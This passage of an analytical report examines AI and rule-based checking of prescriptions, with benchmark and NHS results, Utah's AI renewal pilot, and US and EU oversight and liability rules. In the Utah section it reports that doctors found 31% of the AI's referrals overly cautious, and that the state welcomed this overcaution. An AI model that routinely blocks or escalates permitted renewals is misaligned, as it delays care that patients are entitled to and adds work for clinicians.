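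The time saved may be small, because pharmacists probably already approve simple orders quickly. If they spend 10 seconds on each one, a rule that releases 240 of the 400 orders in a shift saves 40 minutes, enough for an extra 15 seconds on each of the other 160.

Whether patients benefit depends on how many errors the rule releases. Suppose that eight of the 400 orders are wrong, and that a pharmacist who reviews all 400 in a hurry catches 60% of the errors, so 3.2 get through on average. The rule now releases 240 orders without review, and the pharmacist, with more time for the other 160, catches 80% of the errors in them. If the rule releases one of the eight errors, an average of 2.4 get through in total. If it releases three, the average is four, which is worse than having no rule. In this example, the rule reduces errors only if the 60% of orders it releases contain fewer than two of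 the eight errors, or less than a quarter.

That example probably overstates the rule's benefit, because 15 extra seconds seem unlikely to raise a catch rate from 60% to 80%. If the rate rose only to 65%, the rule would do more harm than good once it released more than about one in 13 of the errors without review. The case for the rule is much stronger in a hospital that can't review every order anyway. If pharmacists have time for only half of the orders, using a rule to pick the riskier half is better than reviewing whichever orders arrive before the pharmacy closes.

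The main objection is that a drug can be low-risk for most people but dangerous for a particular patient. Famotidine, the stomach drug that needs a lower dose when the kidneys are weak, would be an obvious candidate for automatic approval if the rule were based only on the drug. A better rule would also require a normal creatinine result, but that result could be from yesterday, and the patient's kidneys could have failed overnight.

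The rule can also be wrong from the start, or stop working when someone changes a drug code, as the amiodarone alert in Boston did. Pharmacists would be slow to notice, since they no longer see the orders the rule releases. A hospital would need them to check a random sample of those orders, which would use up some of the time saved.

### How well do language models review prescriptions?

A second model would need to find errors at least as well as the person it replaces. In *Human-Level and Beyond*, Yang, Bian and colleagues (2025) compared LLMs with pharmacists using RxBench, a prescription-review test they built from eight textbooks for clinical pharmacists. They tested 18 LLMs, listed as released between November 2024 and May 2025, and gave 100 of the questions to 27 pharmacists from three hospitals. The pharmacists had two hours and no reference books. That allowed 72 seconds per question,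 the same time a pharmacist would have per order when reviewing 400 orders in an eight-hour shift.

| Part of the 100-question test | Pharmacists (range across three ranks) | Best LLM |
|---|---|---|
| 51 questions with one right answer | 83.3% to 90.2% correct | 94.1% (Grok-4) |
| 10 questions with several right answers | 20.0% to 23.3% correct | 80.0% (Qwen3-235B) |
| 39 written reviews of a prescription | Average score 0.245 to 0.322 out of 1 | 0.431 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |

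The widest gap comes from only ten questions. In the first row, the best LLM beat the most senior pharmacists by about two questions out of 51. Yang, Bian and colleagues report that lead as statistically significant, but it seems too small to mean much. The written reviews are closest to real work, because the reviewer has to find the problem and propose a correction. The best model earned less than half of the marks on these reviews, and GPT-4o scored 0.230, below all three groups of pharmacists. The marking was strict, since anyone who put the error in the wrong category got zero even if the proposed correction was sound.

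The test also favored the models, because a pharmacist at work can look up a dose or phone the prescriber, and a textbook case includes the facts that matter, which a patient's record may not. The results still suggest that a good LLM has enough drug knowledge to find many textbook errors, perhaps more than a hurried pharmacist without references would. Newer models may well do better.

The models' knowledge was less useful with real patients. In *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care*, Normand, Borsi and colleagues (2025) selected 300 patients from the records of 2,125,549 adults in north-west England, giving extra weight to complicated cases. They kept 277 after excluding those with poor data. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b looked for medication problems in each record and proposed solutions, without access to a drug reference. A clinician experienced in medication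 safety marked the answers.

The model flagged all 206 patients who had a problem and correctly flagged nothing for 59 of the 71 who didn't (83.1%). But it identified every problem correctly in only 121 of the 206 patients, and it proposed a fully correct intervention for only 71 of those 121. Including the 59 patients it correctly didn't flag, the model was completely right for 130 of 277 patients (46.9%, 95% confidence interval 41.1% to 52.8%).

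Normand and colleagues sorted 178 failures into five patterns.

| Failure pattern | Failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence when information was missing | 51 | Withholding methotrexate because of an interacting painkiller, without seeking specialist advice about the risk of relapse |
| Guidelines applied without regard to the patient | 49 | Restarting all the heart drugs that a frail 80-year-old had stopped nine months earlier |
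| Misunderstanding how care works in practice | 30 | Stopping one of two ramipril tablets that together made up the intended 3.75 mg |
| Factual errors | 25 | Claiming that a brand of the angina drug isosorbide mononitrate contained clopidogrel |
| Unsafe steps towards a sensible goal | 23 | Stopping amitriptyline at once instead of tapering it |

Only 14% of the failures were factual errors, so giving the model a drug reference would probably have prevented few of them. The ramipril mistake would have cut the patient's dose by a third. The model had read both strengths correctly but did not take into account that no single tablet contains 3.75 mg.

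A clinician estimated that if someone had followed the model's recommendations without checking them, about 92% of the failures would have caused no harm or mild harm, and 7.5% moderate harm. One failure, abruptly stopping a drug that controlled a patient's heart rate, could have caused severe harm. But these were reviews of long-term medication, where there is usually more time to correct a mistake than there is with a wrong infusion rate.

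The perfect detection rate is probably an overestimate. The clinician saw the model's answers while marking them, and this may have influenced the marking. When Normand's team ran the model ten times per patient, its answers were inconsistent, especially for patients it had first judged to have no problem. It repeated that judgment only 62.9% of the time. From this inconsistency, the team calculated that the model and the clinician should have agreed in at most 87.8% of patients on whether there was a problem. They agreed in 95.7%, and the team attributes the difference to the clinician having seen the model's answers.

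The false alarms also matter for a short-staffed hospital. The model flagged 16.9% of patients who had no problem. If a model that checked orders had the same false alarm rate, and 20 of 1,000 orders were wrong, it would flag about 166 correct orders and at most 20 wrong ones. Someone would have to review every flagged order, and on a night with no pharmacist, that might be the doctor who wrote it.

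### Why two models can make the same mistake

A second model is most useful when it is right where the first is wrong, which it can't be if both depend on the same false fact. For example, a second LLM that reads the same wrong patient weight will confirm the same wrong dose. In the NHS evaluation, the model and the clinician both had only coded entries, such as diagnoses and prescriptions, and no free-text notes. If the only sign of a problem was in a note, both would have missed it, and the result would have counted as correct.

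Models can also share errors because they learned from similar texts. An outdated conversion factor that appears in hundreds of documents may end up in every model trained on them. Models can also lack the same knowledge. Normand and colleagues point out that UK prescribing habits, like combining two tablets to reach a dose, are rarely written down in sources available for training. They report that the failure patterns persisted across the models they tried, which is a reason to doubt that a second model would have corrected the first.

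Two models can be wrong equally often without being wrong on the same cases. On RxBench's full set of 1,150 single-answer questions, Grok-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were each right about 86% of the time, so each got roughly 165 wrong. Yang, Bian and colleagues infer shared error tendencies from the lack of a significant difference between the top models, but equal scores can't show this, because the two models could have failed on the same questions or on entirely different ones. If their errors were unrelated, they would both be wrong on about 24 questions. If they were both wrong on close to 165, the second model would be nearly useless as a check on the first.

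Before relying on a second model, a hospital could run both models on its own past orders and count the failures they share. It would probably gain more by giving the second model different information, such as earlier weights, the trend in creatinine or the nurses' notes, than by buying it from a different company. Normand's team suggests letting a model request missing information instead of forcing it to answer from an incomplete record. That would help with some of the 51 overconfidence failures if someone is there to answer the requests.

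### Helping the reviewer instead

An LLM could also assist a pharmacist who still makes the decision. Yang, Bian and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Ong and colleagues that tested an LLM combined with a document search on 23 complex cases containing 61 prescribing errors. The system's accuracy was 54.1% in "copilot" mode, which is meant for use alongside a person. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how a pharmacist working alone did on the same cases. The earlier experiments with faulty advice suggest that errors missed by an assistant could make the pharmacist's own check worse.

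In a much larger trial, described by Normand and colleagues, Korom and colleagues added a "safety net" based on GPT-4o to the patient records at 15 primary care clinics in Nairobi. Across 39,849 visits, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. The researchers found no case in which the AI's advice had caused harm, but the slight difference in patient-reported outcomes was not statistically significant.

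The trial is better evidence than any benchmark because it involved real patients and a comparison group without AI. But "treatment errors" covers far more than doses, and a clinician was present at every visit. The trial therefore supports giving a reviewer an LLM but offers little support for replacing the reviewer with one.

### Renewing prescriptions in Utah

In January 2026, Utah agreed to let the company Doctronic use AI to renew prescriptions. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that prescribing laws don't technically allow this, but that the state waived its own requirements and the US Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) allows the system, for 12 months, to issue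 30-, 60- or 90-day renewals of any of 192 listed drugs that a licensed clinician has already prescribed. The system may not start a drug, change a treatment plan or handle controlled substances.

Doctronic's AI renews existing prescriptions and doesn't propose new doses, but each renewal assumes that the old dose is still right. The patient first proves their identity and photographs the label or bottle. The software then checks Surescripts, a network that holds prescription and dispensing records, and refers the case to a doctor if it finds a newer prescription with a different dose. Next, the AI asks about side effects, other drugs, allergies, recent illness and blood tests, and refers unclear cases to a doctor. A second LLM reviews every conversation. The pharmacist can see that a renewal came from an AI and can send it to a Doctronic doctor.

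Human review shrinks in three phases.

| Phase | Patients | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| 3 | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |

After seven months the pilot was still in phase 1, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. Its results are therefore not yet evidence about prescribing without prior human review. (Fierce Healthcare describes phase 2 as a 10% sample, but the agreement requires doctors to review every case.)

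In the first five months of Utah's AI prescribing pilot, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a doctor. The reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the other 9%. They considered 31% of the referrals overly cautious. In its data sheet, quoted in TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the state calls overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system.

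The published results also include a higher agreement rate of 97%, which counts a renewal as appropriate if either of two doctors accepted it. The second doctor looked only at cases where the first had hesitated, so this could only raise the rate. The reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, and they judged the cases from the information the AI had gathered. The state has since started an independent review.

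Even at 97%, the later phases would let some doubtful renewals through. Of every 1,000 requests, the AI would recommend 720 renewals, and neither doctor would be satisfied with about 22 of them. In phase 3, all 22 would go to the pharmacy, and doctors would later see one or two of them in the monthly sample. Many might be harmless, since the doctors had asked for more information and hadn't necessarily found an error. The sample can reveal that the system is getting worse, but it comes too late to stop a particular wrong renewal.

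The drug list is an example of a low-risk rule that needed correcting. It was supposed to exclude drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, and clinical experts had reviewed it before the launch. Four months later, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) proposed removing flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug. It also proposed requiring current laboratory values for the anticoagulants apixaban and rivaroxaban, and a recent blood test for chlorthalidone, a diuretic. The original list also includes famotidine and metformin, whose safe doses depend on kidney function.

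A dispensing record shows which drugs a patient collected, but not whether their kidneys have got worse. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy concedes that such changes matter most in long-term illness, which is what the pilot covers. It still recommended encouraging patients, rather than requiring them, to share their full medical record or see a doctor by video, because a strict requirement would shut out people without a regular doctor, about 22% of adults in Utah by one estimate. The office also argues in its memo that ordinary renewals aren't checked especially carefully. Covering doctors often approve them in batches with little individual review, and Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency refill from the dispensing record alone.

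That comparison is partly fair, and patients who run out of a drug can also be harmed. But an emergency refill is a stopgap, whereas Doctronic's system could renew the same dose for months. The patient's own doctor may not find out about the renewals, because the company leaves it to patients to tell their doctors, as Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reports.

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in April that it had learned of the agreement late, and asked the state to suspend the pilot. The state refused, saying that a doctor was reviewing every renewal (Utah Division of Professional Licensing, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation*, 2026). This is a good defence of phase 1 but not of phase 3, which removes that review. The state says that each phase must prove safe before the next begins. After about three months it had received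 no reports of serious safety incidents (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*), but it had no robust evidence of benefit either.

Utah has added pilots with the companies Legion, Nolla and August AI (Bruce, 2026, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*). Doctronic hopes to extend its list to injected drugs, including some for diabetes, once the system has proved safe. If those drugs included insulin, the AI would renew a high-alert drug whose dose often needs to change, under an agreement that doesn't allow it to change doses.

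## What do laws and standards require of the human check?

Prescribing law is based on the assumption that a professional makes the decision, so Utah had to waive some of its requirements before an AI could renew a prescription. Hospital and software rules rest on a similar assumption. This assumption protects patients only if somebody must actually review the dose, has what they need to judge it, and has enough time. US hospital rules are fairly strict about the review itself, while US and EU software rules mostly concern whether a reviewer could judge the advice. None of these rules limits how many orders one person may review.

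### When US law treats the software as a medical device

In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress exempted some decision support from regulation as a medical device. The current interpretation is in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that the US Food and Drug Administration issued in January. Software is exempt if it meets all four of these criteria:

1. It does not analyse a medical image, a signal from a sensor or laboratory instrument, or a pattern such as continuous glucose readings.
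2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a single laboratory result or a guideline.
3. It supports a health professional's decision or gives that professional recommendations.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

FDA recommends that developers meet the fourth criterion by stating who the software is for, listing the inputs it needs, and explaining in plain language how they built and tested it. The software should also point out missing or unexpected inputs, which could include a weight of 44 kg for a six-year-old.

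FDA mentions automation bias as a reason for the fourth criterion, and considers the bias stronger when a decision is urgent. Software for critical, time-sensitive decisions can't meet the criterion, both because of this bias and because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the recommendation. One of FDA's examples of such software is a program that assesses the risk of digoxin poisoning and recommends the antidote.

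The test depends on how urgent the decision is, not on how busy the reviewer is. In several of FDA's examples of exempt software, the professional "is expected to have sufficient time and training". A pharmacist with 400 routine orders in a shift has to hurry, but the orders may still not be time-critical in FDA's sense. The same program would therefore be exempt whether a hospital had ten pharmacists on duty or one.

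The test covers whether the software makes it possible to review a dose, but does not require anyone to do the review. Software that fails the test can still be sold as a regulated device.

FDA gives no example of a calculator that proposes a dose to a clinician. A calculator that displays the weight, the amount per kilogram and the result would probably meet the fourth criterion, because its basis is obvious. The third criterion is harder to meet, because software that gives a "specific preventive, diagnostic, or treatment output or directive" fails it, and a single dose is very specific. But if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device requirements. It applies this policy to software that recommends a specific antibiotic for a clinician to consider. A dose calculator might also qualify, although choosing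 a drug is not quite the same as choosing a dose.

The AI Clinician would very likely count as a medical device if anyone sold it, because decisions about vasopressors are urgent. An insulin calculator for patients also counts as a device, because the exemption covers only software for professionals.

General chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are not regulated as medical devices, although clinicians increasingly use them, according to *Misuse of AI chatbots tops annual list of health technology hazards* (2026) from ECRI, a US patient safety organisation. The exemption test depends on the software's intended use, so a doctor can get a dose from a chatbot whose developer never offered it for that purpose.

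The guidance is not binding, and its history suggests that it could change again. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that critics of the 2022 version argued that FDA had added conditions with no basis in the statute. FDA replaced that version on 6 January 2026 without asking for public comment, which *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) describes as unusual for changes of this size. The commissioner said he wanted to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". FDA issued a corrected version on 29 January.

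### Pharmacist review in US hospitals

The rules for hospitals come much closer to requiring a check of every dose. Hospitals must meet federal conditions to receive payment from Medicare and Medicaid, the public insurance programmes run by the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS). CMS's instructions to inspectors, *Revisions to State Operations Manual (SOM), Appendix A* (2015), call for a pharmacist to review every medication order before the pharmacy dispenses the first dose, except in emergencies. The pharmacist should consider the dose, frequency and route, possible interactions and the patient's other treatment. Inspectors ask the hospital for evidence that these reviews take place.

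CMS also requires an order to include some of the information a reviewer needs, including the patient's age, and the weight when the dose depends on it. CMS warns that errors become more likely if prescribers may record weight in either pounds or kilograms, so each hospital must choose one approach. It could, for example, have everyone enter pounds and let the software convert them, which would have given the right dose to the child whose weight was typed in pounds.

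Before giving a drug, nurses too have a duty to confirm that the dose matches the order and that the ordered dose isn't unsafely high or low. The barcode scan at UCSF checked only whether the dose matched the order.

The requirements are looser when the pharmacy is closed. The federal regulation, as reproduced by FindLaw, allows designated staff to take drugs from the pharmacy when no pharmacist is available. CMS expects hospitals to have pharmacy expertise on call at those times. The Joint Commission, a private body that accredits hospitals, sets out its own standard in *Effectively Managing Medications*. If the pharmacy isn't open around the clock, another qualified health professional reviews orders in the pharmacist's absence, and a pharmacist reviews all of them when the pharmacy opens.

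A hospital can therefore meet the Joint Commission's standard on a night when no pharmacist sees an order before the patient gets the drug. Someone still has to review the order, but a nurse who is qualified to review orders in general may not know how to adjust an antibiotic dose for a patient with failing kidneys.

Automatic approval of low-risk orders would be hard to justify under these standards. Joint Commission's *Medication Dispensing*, an answer for small rural hospitals last updated in 2023, rejects any blanket practice of letting software verify selected drugs. It allows exceptions when waiting for a pharmacist could harm the patient, but hospitals must not use them for convenience. Software may also verify the order when a doctor or other licensed practitioner controls the ordering, preparation and administration of the drug, as can happen in an emergency department. According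 to Joint Commission's *Medication*, a pharmacist does not have to review the order later in that case, though the hospital should consider checking a random sample.

A strict rule doesn't guarantee that reviews happen. Wolters Kluwer (2026), which sells compliance software to pharmacies, lists dispensing drugs before a pharmacist's review among problems related to Joint Commission inspections.

The Joint Commission has also changed its rule because of a shortage of pharmacists. Emergency departments complained that they lacked the time and staff for advance review, so from January 2007 the Joint Commission let pharmacists review those orders up to 48 hours later, according to Relias Media's *Joint Commission allows 48-hour pharmacist review*. It soon suspended the change. Emergency departments reported that they didn't have enough pharmacists to review all the orders afterwards either, according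 to Relias Media's *What surveyors want to see for review of med orders*. The Joint Commission restored the old standard, with its exceptions, while it worked on a new one.

The federal regulation requires a hospital pharmacy to have "an adequate number of personnel" but sets no staffing ratio or minimum hours. The nursing rule, *42 CFR 482.23*, is more specific and requires hospitals to provide nursing services 24 hours a day.

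Since January 2026, one of the Joint Commission's national goals has been that hospitals be staffed to meet their patients' needs, according to AACN's *Nurse Staffing Identified as New Joint Commission National Performance Goal* (2025). Hospital leaders must ensure there are enough qualified staff (Joint Commission). The specific duties described in Becker's Hospital Review's *‘Defining moment’ for nursing* concern nurses, such as having a registered nurse on duty at all times. An inspector could presumably still object to a pharmacist verifying 400 orders a shift, but would have no fixed limit to cite.

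### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The person overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override or stop it, and stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, which the Act calls automation bias.

Article 26 applies to the organisations that use the system, such as hospitals. They must follow the developer's instructions and assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". They must also monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If they suspect a serious risk, they must suspend its use and inform the developer.

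These duties don't require a pharmacist to review every dose. For some uses of remote biometric identification, Article 14 requires two people to confirm each match before anyone acts on it, but it has no equivalent rule for drug doses. Awareness of automation bias is also a limited safeguard, since the medical students in the prescribing experiment relied on faulty alerts despite a warning.

Article 26 doesn't settle whether a hospital must have enough pharmacists to check the AI's recommendations. The "necessary support" it requires could reasonably include enough time and colleagues, but the article also leaves organisations free to arrange their own resources for oversight. A hospital could argue that this lets management decide pharmacist numbers, and a regulator could reply that a pharmacist with no time to check has no real support.

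Whether a dosing tool is high-risk under the EU AI Act depends mainly on EU medical device law. AI that is itself a medical device counts as high-risk if an independent body has to assess it before sale. Software that informs treatment decisions generally needs this assessment, so a learned model sold for choosing doses would normally be high-risk. In 2017, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case involving Philips France that software that uses a patient's data to detect excessive doses is a medical device. A calculator that only applies a formula written by people is probably not AI under the Act, although it can still be a medical device. A general chatbot may not count as high-risk if its developer doesn't intend it for medical use.

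The duties don't apply yet. Amendments that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review. The later date is for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In December 2025, the European Commission also proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act where most of these duties would not apply to them directly. If that becomes law, the oversight duties in their present form might never bind hospitals that use dosing tools.

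| Rule | Must a person review each dose? | Must that person be able to judge it? | Must there be enough reviewers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA exemption test | No | The software must let a professional review its basis | No |
| CMS hospital conditions | Yes, a pharmacist before the first dose, except in emergencies | Orders must include age and, where relevant, weight | An "adequate number", undefined |
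| Joint Commission standards | Yes, with exceptions; another professional may do it while the pharmacy is closed | The reviewer must be qualified | Enough for patients' needs, as judged by the hospital's leaders |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | No | Yes, with training and authority to override | "Necessary support", undefined |

### Who is responsible for a wrong dose

A patient harmed by a wrong dose may have a claim against several parties. In the United States, a negligence case against a doctor, pharmacist or nurse usually depends on whether a reasonably careful peer would have acted differently. A hospital is generally liable for its employees' negligence. It may also be negligent itself, for example if it set up the software badly or gave one pharmacist more orders than they could properly check. The developer could face a product liability claim, but US courts have not agreed on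 when software counts as a product. The EU's new Product Liability Directive explicitly covers software, including AI, that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026.

A pharmacist's approval doesn't automatically clear the prescriber, and following the software is unlikely to be a complete defence for either. Few courts have yet decided how to divide the blame when a reviewer approves an AI's wrong dose.

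The argument for holding a clinician responsible is that somebody needs the authority to refuse a dose and should answer for how they use it. Unlike software, a clinician can examine the patient, question the prescriber and lose a licence. A reviewer who could pass all the blame to the developer would also have less reason to check. FDA's fourth criterion is also based on the idea that professionals rely on their own judgement.

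A reviewer may be blamed for an error they had little chance of catching. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone", because a person with limited control over an automated system can absorb the blame for its failure, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash.

A pharmacist's conviction in Ohio shows how this can happen even without dosing software. In 2006, two-year-old Emily Jerry died after a technician prepared her chemotherapy with a salt solution about 26 times the normal strength. Eric Cropp, the pharmacist who approved it, lost his licence and was sentenced to six months in jail. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP) objected that the pharmacy was short-staffed that day and had a backlog because its computer system had been down, and that Cropp had felt rushed.

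It can still be fair to hold a pharmacist responsible for choosing to dismiss an alert unread when there was time to read it. But the threat of punishment can't give a pharmacist more time or correct a wrong patient weight in the record. The hospital decides how many pharmacists are on duty and what they can see, so it makes more sense to hold the hospital responsible for errors that come from those decisions.

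### How errors become known

Fear of blame also makes errors harder to learn from. The top ten safety concerns in ECRI's *AI use in diagnostic care, rural care access* (2026) include persistent staff shortages and a culture of blame that discourages staff from reporting. About half of patient harms go unreported, according to Office of Inspector General data cited in TechTarget's *ECRI* (2026).

US hospital rules mostly require internal reporting. After an error in giving a drug, staff must immediately tell the patient's doctor and, where appropriate, the hospital's quality programme. CMS also expects hospitals to have a voluntary, non-punitive reporting system. One hospital may therefore know about a software error while others using the same software do not.

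ECRI's Problem Reporting Network has collected reports about medical devices since 1972. On 25 August 2026, ECRI extended it to cover errors, malfunctions and near misses involving AI (ECRI, 2026). Reporting is free and confidential. ECRI investigates each report, tells the sender what it found, and alerts manufacturers, care providers and regulators if it identifies a risk. ECRI notes that nobody centrally tracks how often AI tools in healthcare give wrong answers or how often those answers reach patients.

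ECRI also surveyed 124 people, mostly managers responsible for quality, safety, risk or compliance. In the past year, 31% had seen an AI output they believed was wrong or misleading, 34% had not, and 35% were unsure. Nine percent, or about 11 people, reported that an AI error had reached a patient or affected a care decision. The survey covered all kinds of AI, including software that writes up consultations, so it is weak evidence about dose errors. The share who were unsure is perhaps the most useful result, because people whose job is to monitor safety often couldn't tell whether their AI tools had made a mistake.

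ECRI didn't say in its announcement whether reports will record staffing levels or the time of day. For a wrong dose, the most useful details would be how many pharmacists were on duty, how many orders were waiting, and whether anyone had reviewed the order before the patient got the drug. The last detail would separate errors that a reviewer missed from errors that nobody had a chance to catch.

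In December 2026, ECRI (2026) announced an FDA contract to monitor how AI-enabled medical devices perform in US hospitals. FDA has authorised more than 1,600 such devices. ECRI will analyse 12 months of data from hospitals that join the project, publish the results in an online tool and test some devices itself. This should produce better evidence than voluntary reports, because it doesn't depend on someone noticing an error and deciding to report it. But the contract covers medical devices, so it presumably excludes exempt dosing software and general chatbots. Their errors will probably be found only when somebody reports them.
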